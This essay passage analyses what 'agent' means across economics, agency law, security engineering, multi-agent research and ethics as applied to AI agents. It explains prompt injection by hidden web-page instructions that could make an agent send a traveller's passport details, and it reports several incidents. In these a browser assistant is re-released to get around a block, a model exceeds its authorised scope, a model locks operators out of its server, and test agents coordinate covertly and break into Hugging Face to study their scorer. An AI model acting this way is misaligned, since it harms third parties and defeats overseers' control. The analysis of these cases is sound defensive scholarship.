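If she could watch him work, she would pay him €10 for the careful search and keep 0.8 × 60 − 10 = €38 on average. Since she can't, a fixed fee gives him no reason to search carefully, and the quick look is worth only 0.4 × 60 = €24 to her, before the fee. She does better by promising him a bonus of b euros if the fare is under €150. The careful search then earns him 0.8b − 10 on average and the quick look earns him 0.4b, so he has no reason to choose the quick look once b reaches 25. She pays that €25 bonus 80% of the time, or €20 on average, and keeps 48 − 20 = €28. This is more than she keeps with a fixed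 fee, but €10 less than if she could watch him.

The fare is also an imperfect measure of what she wants. He might get under €150 nine times in ten with no effort, by booking journeys that make her spend a night in Madrid airport. That earns him 0.9b, which is more than 0.8b − 10 for any bonus b. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when part of a job is hard to measure, a principal may do best to pay a fixed wage, with no reward for the measurable part. Russell and Norvig's cleaning robot, which dumps dirt so that it can collect it again, poses the same problem.

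The traveller can't motivate the flight program with a bonus, because money means nothing to it. The nearest equivalent is the reward it received in training, which its developer chose. The developer is an agent of the kind economists usually study, since it may earn commission from airlines and the traveller can't see how its program ranks fares. Better measures, audits and rules on commission therefore apply directly to the developer, but only by analogy to the program. The analogy is also incomplete. The travel agent in the example does too little, but AI agents may also take on tasks nobody gave them, as John Horton, an economist at MIT, pointed out to Kaur.

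*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares reward functions with contracts. Almost every contract is incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter to them. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons. In one example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A worker paid a fixed sum per box has the same gap in his contract, but he walks around the vase because he knows that his employer would object, that custom would support her, and that a court might make him pay for the damage.

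Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that writing a better contract is only part of the answer. Because contracts rely on law and custom to supply the missing terms, the two proposed building AI that can work out those terms. Language models have made part of this easier than it looked in 2019, since a model trained on human writing can usually infer that people don't want their vases broken, though it may still fail to act on this. The worker also has a job and savings to lose, and nothing comparable enforces the implied terms of a prompt.

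### The law of agency

Courts apply the law of agency to fill gaps in the arrangement between a principal and a human agent. The American Law Institute summarises the US version in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which judges often consult. The principal and the agent must both *consent* to the agent acting for the principal, but neither payment nor a written contract is necessary. The principal must also have *control*, meaning she can give instructions while the work goes on. Someone who buys seats and resells them to her at his own risk is a supplier, not her agent.

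*Authority* determines which of the agent's acts bind his principal. He has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes she wants, given what she has told him. He has apparent authority if the airline reasonably believes he can act for her because of something she said or did. Suppose she has let the airline accept his bookings for years. She then privately tells him to spend no more than €150, but he books a seat at €210. She has to pay the airline because it didn't know about the limit, but she can claim her loss from him. He also owes her *loyalty*, which means acting for her benefit. If an airline secretly pays him commission, he has to hand it over to her.

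Lawyers who think in these terms look for agents who exceed their authority or serve somebody else, and their main remedy is to make someone pay. Software fits this scheme badly. The flight program can take instructions and observe a spending limit, but it can't consent, and it owns nothing that a court could award to the traveller. The *Restatement*'s commentary excludes computer programs, describing them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, makes the vocabulary more confusing. It allows "electronic agents" to form a contract with no person looking on, but its drafters explained that an electronic agent is a tool, which means it isn't an agent in the common-law sense.

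Air Canada tried to benefit from the ambiguity. The chatbot on its website had wrongly told a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission because it implied that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

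Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used agency law differently in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), combining it with the economists' theory to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to software. An AI agent may know things its user doesn't, it needs some discretion to be useful, and it may serve its developer or an advertiser at the user's expense. Kolt argued that the usual remedies may fail, because pay and penalties don't motivate software as they motivate people, and nobody can closely supervise a system that acts very fast, on a very large scale and for reasons people can't interpret. He proposed designing agents to take account of people other than their users, making their activities visible to outsiders, and deciding in advance how developers and users will share liability.

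Software can't consent or be sued, which is a strong objection to saying that the flight program itself owes the traveller loyalty. The objection is much weaker against Kolt's argument, because a legislature could impose the duty on the company. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, took a related view in 2024. They described AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions, and wanted courts to hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards of conduct. A court could then ask whether it was reasonable to let a program spend €210, without asking what the program meant to do.

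### The web's user agent

Programs that fetch web pages have identified themselves since the 1990s with a line of text called the *User-Agent* header. The technical standard for the web's protocol, last revised in 2022, uses "user agent" for any program that starts a request, even if no person is using the program at the time. The standard lists light bulbs among its examples.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, is considering a more demanding meaning. Its draft *Web User Agents* (2026) defines a web user agent as software that interacts with websites on behalf of its user, including AI systems that browse or act for someone. The draft gives such software duties of protection, honesty and loyalty. Loyalty means putting the user's interests ahead of everyone else's, including those of the company that made the software. A user agent may charge a fair price that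 the user accepted beforehand, but a flight program funded by undisclosed commissions would breach the duty. Lawyers would recognise most of this from the law of agency. W3C has not endorsed the draft, and it gives users no right to sue.

The AI search company Perplexity relied on a similar idea in a dispute with Amazon, calling the Assistant in its Comet browser a user agent with the same permissions as the user. The Assistant can shop through a user's Amazon account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, written for Amazon at the end of October, Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to make Comet's agents identify themselves and to stop presenting Comet as Google Chrome. He said that when Amazon blocked the Assistant in August, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around the block. Perplexity accused Amazon of blocking user choice with "litigious bullying", Digital Commerce 360 (2025)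 reported.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and the following March a judge barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so Perplexity's appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity, explained that Comet has three parts. The browser and the Assistant run on the user's computer, while Perplexity's servers receive information about the page and select the next action. Only the browser contacts Amazon. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Perplexity also argued that any intent belonged to the user, who had directed the Assistant's actions. A Stockopedia report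 of the June hearing quotes one judge asking, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person". Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the judges read "whoever" as referring to a person, and that the person entering Amazon's computers was the user. Perplexity had promoted the Assistant as something like an employee who works for you, but it won partly because the court did not consider the Assistant a person. A human shopper who did the same after Amazon had told them to stay away might have broken the law.

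The judges wrote that they were not establishing a legal regime for agentic AI, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds. They noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's account, asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users.

The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint in which Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also reports that Amazon blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, for entering the store without permission. In the latest decision, on 1 December 2026,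 a federal judge in California trimmed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Amazon can show that Perplexity's own servers enter its store in any version of the product, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning may not protect Perplexity for that version.

### The confused deputy

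Kaba's letter also cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal its users' data. A hijacked browser assistant is dangerous because it can reach whatever its user has given it access to. Security engineers use "agent" to mean a program that holds somebody's permissions, and they had studied how such programs go wrong long before anyone connected a language model to a browser.

Norm Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in a certain directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the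 billing file. The compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to alter that file, even though the user did not.

Nobody had broken into the computer, and the compiler had worked as written. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. His remedy was the *capability*, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who wants debugging output must then give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no ordinary user has one for the billing records.

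A language model that calls tools is even easier to confuse. Its context combines the developer's instructions, the traveller's request and whatever the tools have returned into one stream of text. Developers train models to give some of this text priority over the rest, but the training doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose the flight program opens a hotel's web page containing a hidden sentence that tells AI assistants to send the guest's passport details to a particular address. The program may treat the sentence as an instruction and use its access to the traveller's files, which the sentence's writer doesn't have, to carry it out. Security engineers call this *prompt injection*. It can happen even to a program whose only goal is to obey the traveller, because the program can mistake a stranger's words for hers.

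The oldest remedy is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. A flight program without permission to send messages can't email a passport to anyone. Simon Willison warned in 2025 against combining access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way of sending information out, because an attacker needs all three to steal data this way. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter defence called CaMeL. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before any outside text arrives. Ordinary code then carries out the plan and uses a form of Hardy's capabilities to track where each piece of data came from and where it may go. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

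Permissions can allow more than a principal has authorised. The traveller's card may let the program spend €2,000 although she told it to stay under €150. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had cancelled an October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. "Authorised scope" is the language of delegated authority, and a court could similarly ask whether the travel agent who spent €210 had exceeded the authority given. Exceeding that scope doesn't imply that the model had an aim of its own. It might have misinterpreted its limits, or training might have favoured finishing a task over respecting them. These causes would need different remedies, but tighter permissions would reduce the damage in either case.

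### Loyal programs, bad results

A program can stay within its authority, obey only its principal and still contribute to a bad result. For example, ten travellers might each want one of the last 20 seats on the morning flights to Lisbon, on an airline that lets customers hold seats free for a day. Each traveller's program tries to hold three seats while she decides, as she would want. The first six programs take 18 seats, the seventh takes the last two, and three travellers get nothing, even though there were enough seats for everyone.

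*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) calls this type of failure *conflict*. The term covers any case where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, including both competition for seats and war. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it. For example, two programs working for one traveller might both book her outward flight, each assuming that the other is booking the return. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as airlines' pricing programs keeping fares high together. An agent here is one decision-maker among several, as it was for the multi-agent researchers of the 1990s. These failures can occur even when every agent is aligned with its own principal.

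In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple reinforcement learners set prices against each other in a simulated market. Without exchanging messages, the learners came to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Each learner set prices only to increase its owner's profit, as its owner wanted, and a court looking for an agreement between the owners would find none. Sara Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

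Programs can also reinforce one another's mistakes. Kaur describes how Evan Ratliff, a journalist, staffed a start-up with AI agents. When the agents talked about weekend hikes, he joked to them that it sounded like the beginnings of a company retreat. Although they could never attend a retreat, they had exchanged more than a hundred messages planning one by the time he came back.

Someone who inspected only one of these programs might find nothing wrong. Multi-agent researchers therefore want developers to test systems in groups, and they study shared protocols, ways of identifying other people's agents, and rules for the markets where agents meet. The airline, for example, could solve its problem by letting each traveller hold only one seat. It is harder to say how often such failures will occur outside the laboratory, since many of the experiments used small simulated worlds. However,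 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 AI agents had joined a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Who is responsible?

If ten loyal programs leave three travellers without seats, it is hard to name anyone who did wrong. Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The Responsibility Gap* describes this sort of difficulty with machines that learn. The manufacturer can't predict what such a machine will do, the operator can't fully control it, and blaming the machine seems pointless.

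In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) identify eight themes, including responsibility, in 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents. In their everyday programming example, an agent that adds a feature to an app also sets how long the app keeps its users' data. If a developer approves the whole change at once, perhaps nobody has deliberately chosen that period. They advise software teams to decide which choices an agent must refer to a person, to keep each change small enough to review, and to record who approved what.

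Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face took a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They ranked systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the levels between, the model may choose tools or keep a loop running. At the highest, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code without constraints set in advance. They mainly argued that the risk to people rises as they give up more control. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They recommended agents that leave people some control.

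Mitchell and colleagues' ranking is a reason for more caution at each level, but it doesn't show why a ban should begin at the top. Risk also depends on what a system can reach. A fully autonomous agent on an isolated test computer may endanger fewer people than a fixed workflow connected to a power station. Human control can also be a formality if the person only clicks "approve". Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

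Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, accepts that AI systems are agents but denies that they are intelligent. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) argues that machines can now act successfully without any of the understanding a person would need for the same task. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), written with Jeff Sanders, requires an agent to interact with its environment, to change its own state without an outside trigger, and to change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system qualifies depends on which of its features an observer considers, which anticipates Abel and colleagues' reference frames. Floridi and Sanders held that such an agent can be *accountable*, meaning that people can identify it as the source of a harm and correct, disconnect or delete it. They held that it can't be *responsible*, because it has no mental states that would make praise or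 blame appropriate.

Other philosophers deny that computers are moral agents. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson argued that a moral agent must have mental states, including an intention to act, which computers lack, and that the purposes we find in a computer come from the people who design and use it. Her account of purposes fits Hardy's compiler well but a trained network less well, because a network may pursue an outcome that nobody intended, as Langosco and colleagues' did when it ran past the coin. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argued instead that algorithms aren't moral agents because they feel nothing and so can't understand what it is to hurt someone. Her argument applies equally to trained networks, but it depends on a claim about feeling that is difficult to test.

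In practice, all three would look to people when something goes wrong, so they disagree more about the word "agent" than about the remedy. Davidson's standard also points to a person. A traveller who deliberately runs the flight program may be the agent of a mistaken purchase, because she meant to run it. This resembles the Ninth Circuit's conclusion that the user enters Amazon's computers. Being the agent doesn't necessarily make her blameworthy, since the developer may have known about a fault she couldn't have discovered.

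The table sets out what each group means by "agent", the harm it expects and the remedy it favours.

| Group | What an agent is | Harm it predicts | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | A decision-maker with interests of its own who acts for a principal | It neglects whatever the principal can't observe or measure | Better measures, monitoring, suitable incentives, and norms that fill gaps in instructions |
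| Lawyers | A person who consents to act for a principal under her control | It exceeds its authority or serves someone else | Limits on authority, duties of loyalty, and liability for the people and companies behind software |
| Security engineers | A program that holds somebody's permissions | A stranger gets it to misuse those permissions | Fewer permissions, capabilities, and separation of instructions from outside text |
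| Multi-agent researchers | One decision-maker among several | Miscoordination, conflict or collusion | Tests of whole groups, shared protocols and rules for markets |
| Ethicists | Something that acts, with or without intentions, depending on the philosopher | Nobody answers for the harm, or the wrong person does | Human control over important choices, records of approval, and limits on autonomy |

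## Do risk arguments fail when the meaning of "agent" changes midway?

*Equivocation* is the use of one word with two meanings in an argument, so that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an airline carries light bags free, and a passenger argues that her suitcase should go free because it is pale yellow and therefore light. The mistake is obvious because weight and colour are unrelated. LaCroix and colleagues distinguish such *homonymy*, where a word has unrelated meanings, from *polysemy*, where the meanings are related. The meanings of "agent" are related, which makes it much easier to switch between them without noticing.

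An argument about AI risk can go wrong in the same way:

1. Agents seek power.
2. Companies now sell agents.
3. Therefore, companies now sell things that seek power.

The claim about power comes from work on instrumental convergence and is best supported for systems that plan for distant outcomes. The claim about companies is true of language models that call tools in a loop. The table shows what happens to each claim if "agent" keeps the same meaning throughout.

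| If "agent" means | "Agents seek power" | "Companies now sell agents" |
|---|---|---|
| A system that steers towards a distant outcome by whatever means work | Plausible, with Bostrom's qualifications | Not established |
| A language model that calls tools in a loop until it stops | Not established | True |
| Someone who acts for a principal | False of many, such as messengers | Disputed, since software can't consent |

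No row supports both claims. Keeping to one row makes the argument valid, but one of its premises then lacks adequate support. The conclusion could still be true, since a bad argument for something isn't evidence against it.

Hardly anyone would write the argument out in three lines. The meaning usually changes in passing, as it nearly does in the introduction to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). A single sentence there says that people are promoting agents built from language models as the next big advance, and that researchers have identified agentic systems as a source of catastrophic risk. For the risk, the paper cites Ngo and colleagues, who were writing about goals that networks might learn in training, whether or not anyone sold those networks as agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* doesn't draw the faulty conclusion, though a hurried reader might.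 It goes on to ask when anyone is justified in saying that a system has goals.

The same mistake can make a product sound safer than it is. A human agent owes loyalty to his principal, so a customer might infer that the "agent" she has bought owes her loyalty too. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the word has different meanings in law and computer science. In computer science, an agent is a tool that extends what a person can do, while in law an agent extends the principal's legal personality.

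### "It's only a loop"

People who want to dismiss the danger sometimes make the opposite error:

1. An LLM agent is only a loop.
2. A loop can't pursue goals.
3. Therefore, an LLM agent can't pursue goals.

Here "loop" changes its meaning from a piece of code to the whole system. The dozen or so lines of code that call a model, run its tools and add the results to its context don't pursue anything. But the whole system also includes a network with billions of parameters, and the code is almost no guide to what that network will do, so we can't conclude from the code alone that the system doesn't pursue anything.

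*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a better example, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. This network can play at a high level without looking ahead, by responding only to the position on the board. A mechanical description would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but someone who assumes that the network's goal is to win at Go can describe it in a few words and predict its play fairly well. So a goal can explain the behaviour of a purely reactive mechanism.

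The meaning of "pursue goals" can change too. If it requires understanding or conscious intention, perhaps no program can do it. But a program needs neither to keep working around obstacles, and that behavior is what would make it hard to stop. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) concludes that these systems are not agents in the normal sense, and that treating them as if they were makes them less useful. That may well be right, but it would not follow that they are harmless, because a system can steer towards an outcome without being a normal agent.

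### Two ways to repair the argument

Someone who thinks that companies are selling power-seekers can show that the products have the property on which the claim about power depends. Alternatively, she can restate the argument without the word "agent":

1. A system that keeps steering towards a distant outcome when circumstances change has reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped.
2. This product steers towards distant outcomes in that way.
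3. Therefore, this product has those reasons.

The new version is valid, and it makes the missing evidence obvious. Quoting an advertisement can't establish the claim about the product. The conclusion is also weaker, since a system with a reason to avoid shutdown can have a better reason to allow it.

Restating an argument sometimes shows that it never depended on goals. The worry about prompt injection, for example, requires no claim about a program's goals, so it already applies to today's products.

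*Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) favours the second repair on a larger scale. It argues that calling systems "agentic" is a useful rule of thumb but can mislead and hide how language models compute their outputs, and recommends that researchers turn to other frameworks. I doubt that changing the vocabulary alone is enough. People also use "goal-directed" loosely, and its meaning can shift within an argument just as easily unless somebody explains how to tell whether a system qualifies.

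### How to test for a goal

Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have proposed formal tests, all of which owe something to Dennett's intentional stance.

Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of predicting a system. A *device* follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* acts, perhaps imperfectly, to reach some goal. Their method begins with even odds between the two and updates them with Bayes' rule:

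P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over all the possible rules. The test case was a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The goals were to reach one balloon or another. A rule could depend only on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules.

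The odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and roughly 900 to one in favour of an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. A meandering route to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, gave odds of nearly 100,000 to one for an agent, because that balloon was so hard to reach that a simple rule was unlikely to produce even a clumsy route to it. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although one could describe it as wanting to avoid walls.

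The odds depend on which rules and goals the observer allows and how likely she thinks each is beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this, so they call their definition relative.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

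Their example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, against 0.3 if it chooses left. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to the left, the cheese was part of its reason for going right. The experimenter can instead leave the cheese usually on the right and change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese should then choose left to slide right.

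A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, in reinforcement learning, they generally don't count a trained network with fixed parameters as an agent, but they do count the training process that produced it. Sutton and Barto would agree about the trained network, since it no longer learns.

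Language models complicate this verdict because they can be told about a change. Suppose the flight program's instructions explain that the tool named "book" now cancels tickets and the tool named "cancel" books them. If the program then uses "cancel" to buy seats, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do, without retraining. An Atari network has no way to receive such a message. By this test, some LLM agents qualify as agents more clearly than many of the earlier learning systems that were called agents.

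MacDermott and colleagues wanted a number instead of a yes or no. Their measure is the improvement in prediction that an observer gets by assuming that the system is pursuing a given goal, compared with guessing at random. For a single choice among n actions, it is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The policy π_β chooses actions at random when β = 0, and comes closer to always choosing the best action for the goal as β grows. The observer picks the β that best predicts the system's behaviour, so an incompetent system can still count as pursuing the goal.

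Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese and 0.2 to moving away, so the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour just as well.

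MacDermott and colleagues tested their goal-directedness score in a small simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind. The score fell as they made the policy more random and as they made the goal easier to reach. Ease matters because success at an easy task is weak evidence that the policy was pursuing the goal.

The measure has a weakness similar to the one Shah objects to in the coherence arguments. Any system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to perform the actions it performs. An observer therefore has to choose a goal outside the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model on the text it produces would show very little. The observer could instead score the flight program on whether the traveller ends up with a ticket.

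They also proved that if a system's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, a system that is goal-directed towards next week must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow. Researchers can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal in its early effects. But a system that is strongly goal-directed towards tomorrow may not be goal-directed towards next week at all, and the argument about power depends on long-term goals.

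These tests give different results for a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues regard it as a borderline case because it can be described about as briefly by a rule as by a goal. Kenton and colleagues exclude it unless its designers count as part of the system. It would score very high on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if the goal were a steady room temperature. Anyone who claims that a product "is an agent" or "has goals" should therefore say which test it would pass.

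### What language models do with a goal

A program may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these causes. They defined goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They first measured each model's abilities on small subtasks, then gave it a longer task that required the same abilities in combination. The tasks involved gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan.

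Suppose that in separate exercises the flight program checks and compares fares well enough that it should find the cheapest acceptable flight 90% of the time. If it finds that flight in only 60% of full bookings, perhaps because it stops after looking at two airlines, it isn't fully using its abilities toward that goal. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

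This result counts against treating those models as determined maximisers, but the models date from early 2025. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on complete runs of tool-use tasks, which rewards the persistence that Everitt and colleagues found lacking. A model could score well on their measure and still pose no danger, because the measure concerns goals that somebody has given it.

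*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in more detail. The researchers chose it partly because it is small enough to study its internal workings. The model received a text map of a maze and had to walk to a goal square, one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with six densities of wall. There were ten mazes for each combination of size and density, and the model attempted each maze ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs.

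The model chose good moves less often as the mazes grew larger and more crowded. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this from a system that responds to where the goal is, rather than one that has learned to favour, say, the right-hand side. The network that ran past the coin in Langosco and colleagues' experiment would have failed this test.

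Arghal and colleagues then added a locked door, so the model had to fetch a key before it could reach the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs. It can therefore pursue one thing as a means to another, which is the ability that instrumental convergence depends on, but collecting a key that the maze requires is much narrower than collecting resources in general.

With the door removed, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than without the key (71.4% against 75.5%). A system that pursued the goal efficiently would ignore the key. A plausible explanation is that keys usually matter in the games and stories the model learned from, so it has something like a habit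 of fetching them.

The researchers also trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to read information from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. As the model reasoned in text, the information in its internal activity shifted from the maze's layout towards the next move. This is some evidence that the goal is represented inside the system, unlike Shah's invented utility functions, but it doesn't prove that the network uses the map.

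So the first repair partly succeeds. There is good evidence that a language model can work towards a goal it has been given, adjust to changes and take intermediate steps. But the claim about power depends on goals that extend beyond a single short run. In these experiments the goal came from the prompt, the run ended within a few dozen moves, and nothing the model could do would have helped it in a later run.

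### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model that somebody chose fits a system.

Their main difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within an hour. Each description fits the same behaviour, and one can always add another condition. They think looking inside the system doesn't help, because a researcher who trains a probe to detect goals must already have decided which examples count as having a goal.

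They also describe cases where the mathematics gives strange results. If there is no cheese, wandering at random works as well as any other strategy. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero here, which seems right, because a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. A harder case has two mice in one grid, each watching the other. One may walk away from the cheese as a bluff. The measure can't represent this because it treats everything outside the system as an environment that doesn't reason about the system. Methods that can represent it soon require too much computation.

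I think Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an observer has to make choices, but wrong to conclude that the result can't be objective. Two people who agree on the goal, the grid and the mouse's options will calculate the same score, much as Abel and colleagues' observers can agree once they share a frame. The choice often hardly matters. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's own examples, a language model blocks people's access to the server it runs on. Its operators may not know whether it is protecting its parameters, its task or its score, but all three descriptions predict that it will resist if they try to get back in.

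The objection has more force when somebody uses past behaviour to predict what a system will do in a new situation. The network that looked for cheap flights and the one that looked for early flights behaved identically until the cheapest flight left in the afternoon, so no score calculated from the earlier bookings could have distinguished them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 gave people a way to test these descriptions. OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. It published an account in August, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

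METR also investigated, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

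One can describe the agents as a goal-directed system. They were being tested, information about the scorer would help them do well, and they went to great lengths to get it. This explains their odd choice of target and resembles Cohen and colleagues' prediction that a capable learner will investigate what its reward depends on. But it doesn't explain why some 500 agents stayed out of the attack. It also leaves open whether the others wanted a high score or had merely picked up a habit of studying scorers during training. Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests an experiment in which OpenAI would repeat the test in a properly sealed copy and tell the agents beforehand how the scorer works. If they then left the copy of Hugging Face alone, they were probably after the information.

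A lawyer might compare the agents to representatives who exceeded their authority, although strictly the law would treat them as OpenAI's instruments. OpenAI had set them to practise attacks, so breaking into computers was part of their work, but Hugging Face had never agreed to be a target. With this comparison, we can explain what was wrong without a theory of the agents' motives, and Hugging Face knows to ask OpenAI for an explanation. The comparison is less useful for preventing a repeat, because it doesn't show whether the agents misunderstood their limits or disregarded them.

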